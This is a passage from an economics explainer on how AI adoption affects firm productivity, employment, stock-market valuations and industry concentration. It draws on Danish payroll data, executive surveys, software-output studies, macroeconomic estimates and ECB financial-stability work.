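The effect of non-adopters' losses on aggregate productivity depends on their share of output. If, for illustration, adopters account for a fifth of output, a gap of 8.87% between adopters and other firms and a total gain of 0.61% would mean that productivity rose by about 7.7% at adopters and fell by about 1.2% at the others. Ignoring those losses and treating the whole gap as adopters' gain would give an aggregate gain of about 1.8%, nearly three times the actual total.

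A firm that loses customers to a rival looks less productive if it can't shrink its workforce and equipment straight away, so business stealing could explain the decline. But it doesn't explain why the estimated total is positive. Babina and colleagues found that AI-investing industries grew, and Barwick and colleagues found larger markets on a Chinese shopping platform. Both results also suggest that business stealing isn't the only effect.

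The 0.61% comes from data that end before ChatGPT and leave out financial firms. If the 8.87% is a lasting difference in the level of productivity, it would be wrong to count the 0.61% again each year. Company accounts also record sales in money, so a firm that uses AI to charge higher prices can look more productive without producing more.

#### Owners and workers in Denmark

After ChatGPT's release, American job advertisements fell in occupations whose core tasks AI could do, but advertisements don't show what happened to firms that used AI. Denmark has unusually good data on this. Its statistics office has asked firms about AI every year since 2022, and a payroll register records every wage payment by month. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study for Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, combines the two. It compares employment at each firm that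 first reported using AI in 2023 with that firm's own trend from 2021 and 2022, then compares these gaps with those at firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

Employment at firms that adopted AI was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment was about 15% below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend but moved jobs from occupations exposed to AI into others. Firms mostly hired fewer people rather than laying staff off. Adopters' employment in exposed occupations fell to 25% below trend, compared with 7% below in other occupations, and wages didn't change.

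A small firm might spend 60% of its sales on wages and keep 10% as profit. If its sales held up, employing 15% fewer people at the same pay would save 9% of sales and nearly double its profit. But about half of the Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. They may have spent the savings on the technology, or their sales may also have grown more slowly, which a study of employment can't show.

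Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. A firm that expects a few weak years has reason both to hire less and to look for cheaper ways of working. Among the small firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the gap between the two groups was clearest around the middle of the growth range. Firms with plenty of new work may have used AI to do more of it, while others used it to avoid hiring. Alternatively, firms with middling prospects may have been the ones that turned to AI to save money.

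The adopters that seem to have saved labour have fewer than 100 staff, and firms that small are rarely listed. The adopters most like listed companies kept their total headcount on trend. If investors bought large companies' shares because they expected smaller workforces, the Danish data don't yet show those reductions.

European data do not show job losses either. In the speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, attributes the 4% productivity gain at EU firms that adopted AI to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment or software. Firms have to pay for that capital, so the improvement in efficiency is smaller than 4%.

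#### What executives expect

Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The average gain over the past three years was 0.29%. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%, so a little over half of the expected gain would come from extra output and the rest from employing fewer people. British firms that expected to cut jobs thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less, which is also how Danish firms adjusted.

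These executives' forecasts of sales and employment for the coming year have usually been accurate, which is a reason to take them seriously. But a firm's expected output may include sales taken from competitors. If A and B in the example each expected to win 10% of the other's customers, their combined forecasts would show growth even if the market didn't grow. The survey also leaves out firms that haven't been founded yet, and it doesn't ask executives about jobs that would be created if AI made people richer. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

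### From listed firms to the whole economy

A country's stock market doesn't match its economy. A large American technology company earns profits in many countries, so its share price reflects customers' gains abroad as well as at home. Lane reports that euro-area payments to US owners of intellectual property have risen fivefold in a decade. European firms could become more productive by using American AI while American shareholders collect much of the profit. In that case, American share prices would overstate the gain to American productivity, and European share prices would understate Europe's.

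Extrapolating from firms to industries is also risky. In Denmark, employment fell in the industries most exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues found that adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the difference between more and less exposed industries. The rest arose because exposed industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Economy-wide employment was barely affected.

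#### Reading software productivity from share returns

Borri and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab that estimates how much investors expect AI to raise productivity in software engineering. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* bases this estimate on how firms' share prices move with an index of AI shares.

Economists could use share returns to estimate how much AI lowers firms' costs. For example, suppose two firms both earn a profit of 10% of sales, but one spends 10% of its sales on software engineers and the other spends 2%. If AI cuts the cost of engineering by a quarter, profit rises by 25% at the first firm and by 5% at the second. An economist who sees the first firm's value rise by 20 percentage points more than the second's can infer that engineering costs fell by a quarter.

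The calculation assumes that owners keep the whole saving. If competition forces firms to pass half of it on to customers, the gap in value is only 10 points, and the economist would infer a productivity gain half as large as the true one. A harder problem is that many firms with large engineering teams also sell software, and their shares fell in early 2026 because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Under this calculation, that fall would imply that AI had made engineers less productive. Any estimate of this kind has to separate what a firm saves on engineers from the threat AI poses to its products.

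Software output can also be measured directly, but AI's measured effect depends on what counts as output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and bring it to users. An investor who priced in a 180% rise in output would have been far too optimistic so far.

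#### Estimates for whole economies

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. Lane collects several from the economists Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Bergaud, and from the OECD, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. The table compares them with the two firm-based figures. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, so unlike total factor productivity it also rises when firms give workers more equipment.

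| Source | What it estimates | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2025 | Total factor productivity | At most 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Bergaud, 2024 | Productivity, euro area | 0.29% a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.68 points a year (median) |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity, countries with high exposure and wide adoption | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity | About 1.5 points a year for a decade |
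| McKinsey, 2023 | Productivity, AI combined with other automation | Up to 3.4 points a year |
| Acharya and colleagues | Total factor productivity, from listed firms' adoption | 0.61% in a representative year |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Sales per employee, as executives expect | 1.4% over three years |

Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects 5% of the economy's work by value and saves 15% of the cost, the gain is 0.75%. If it affects 20% and saves 30%, the gain is 6%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from assumptions about these two numbers, which can't be worked out from share prices. The calculation also leaves out faster invention, the channel Acharya and colleagues emphasise. Lane notes that estimates are larger when AI speeds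 up research and much smaller when a few hard-to-automate tasks hold everything else back.

Executives' answers about the recent past differ almost as much. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American firms reported an average gain of less than 0.3% over three years. The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, found an average gain in labour productivity from AI investment of 1.8% in 2025 alone, with 3.0% expected in 2026, according to its *AI Survey Appendix*. The two surveys reached different firms, and Yotzov and colleagues offered five broad answers and assigned a number to each. A few large answers could also have raised the average in the CFO Survey.

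National statistics don't settle how much generative AI has raised productivity. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI already has a material effect on American productivity figures. It estimates that software and research on software contributed half of the 2% average yearly growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. But much of that software has little to do with generative AI, which became widely available only near the end of the period. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* argues that AI is unlikely to have been the only initial cause of the recent acceleration in productivity, which began when AI investment was still small and coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes after the pandemic. AI could still be contributing now.

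### A concentrated stock market and concentrated industries

Industry concentration is the share of an industry's sales that its largest firms hold. A stock market is concentrated when a few companies make up a large share of its total value. One can change without the other because market value depends on expected future profits as well as present sales, and because the largest companies may not compete with one another.

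The Gordon formula shows how much concentration in stock market value can differ from concentration in sales. In a simple example, two firms will each pay out 5 next year, and investors require an 8% return from both. If investors expect payouts to grow by 3% a year at one firm and 6% at the other, the firms are worth 100 and 250. The faster-growing firm then accounts for 71% of their combined value, even if their sales are equal. If the required return on both falls to 7%, the values rise to 125 and 500, and the faster-growing firm's share rises to 80%, with no change in either firm's customers or plans. Lower interest rates alone can therefore make the stock market more concentrated, as can optimism about a few firms.

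The largest companies in the stock market may lead different industries. If investors doubled the value of a chip designer, an online shop and a search engine, the stock market would become more concentrated even if each firm's share of its own industry stayed the same. Industry concentration can also rise without showing up in share prices, for example if a private wholesaler buys its local competitors.

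Forecasting that AI will concentrate industries requires evidence on sales, and that evidence is mixed. Babina and colleagues found that American industries that invested more in AI in the 2010s became more concentrated, but since ChatGPT's release, European banks' risk estimates have risen for market leaders relative to their smaller competitors. A leading firm's high share price adds little to either result, because investors may expect the firm to take its rivals' customers or expect the whole industry to grow with market shares unchanged.

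### What authorities can learn from share prices

Competition authorities usually start from sales rather than share prices. They define a market by asking what customers could buy instead, and then often calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. For firms A and B, the index rises from 50² + 50² = 5,000 to 60² + 40² = 5,200 when A wins some of B's customers. This doesn't mean customers are worse off, since A may have won them by serving them better. Authorities also need to know whether new firms could enter and whether A can now raise its prices.

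Share prices can still help an authority decide where to look. If A's value had doubled while its profit rose by a fifth, investors would be expecting much more growth or many years of weak competition. The authority could then check whether rivals can get the data, computing power and AI models they need to compete. It would also have to choose the right market to examine, because small sellers who rent AI from a platform may make retailing less concentrated while the supply of AI tools becomes more concentrated.

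Central banks have a different interest in share prices, because a fall can damage the financial system whatever AI does for productivity. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) also covers the rest of the economy. The European Central Bank (ECB) published it on November 18, 2026, as a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review*. On November 12, it had published Steffensen's study of exposed European firms. An ECB blog post had already warned that a correction in AI shares could be painful for Europe.

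A supervisor can judge the risk to financial stability from who owns the shares and how much they have borrowed, without knowing whether the prices were justified. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, shares in a successful new technology can crash even though every investor is rational. A fund with 100 of chip shares, half of them bought with borrowed money, has 50 of its own. A 25% fall, like the one in chip shares over October and November 2026, wipes out half of that 50, and the fund may have to sell shares into a falling market to repay its lenders. A pension fund with no debt would lose 25% of its holding in the same fall but would not be forced to sell.

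Lane separately assesses how much AI will add to growth, using surveys of AI use, investment figures and patents. Lane expects AI's long-run effect to remain disputed for a long time and concentrates on the shorter run, where the speed of adoption matters most. If European firms adopt AI more slowly than American ones, the productivity gap between the two economies could widen, even if European investors own enough American shares to profit from the difference.
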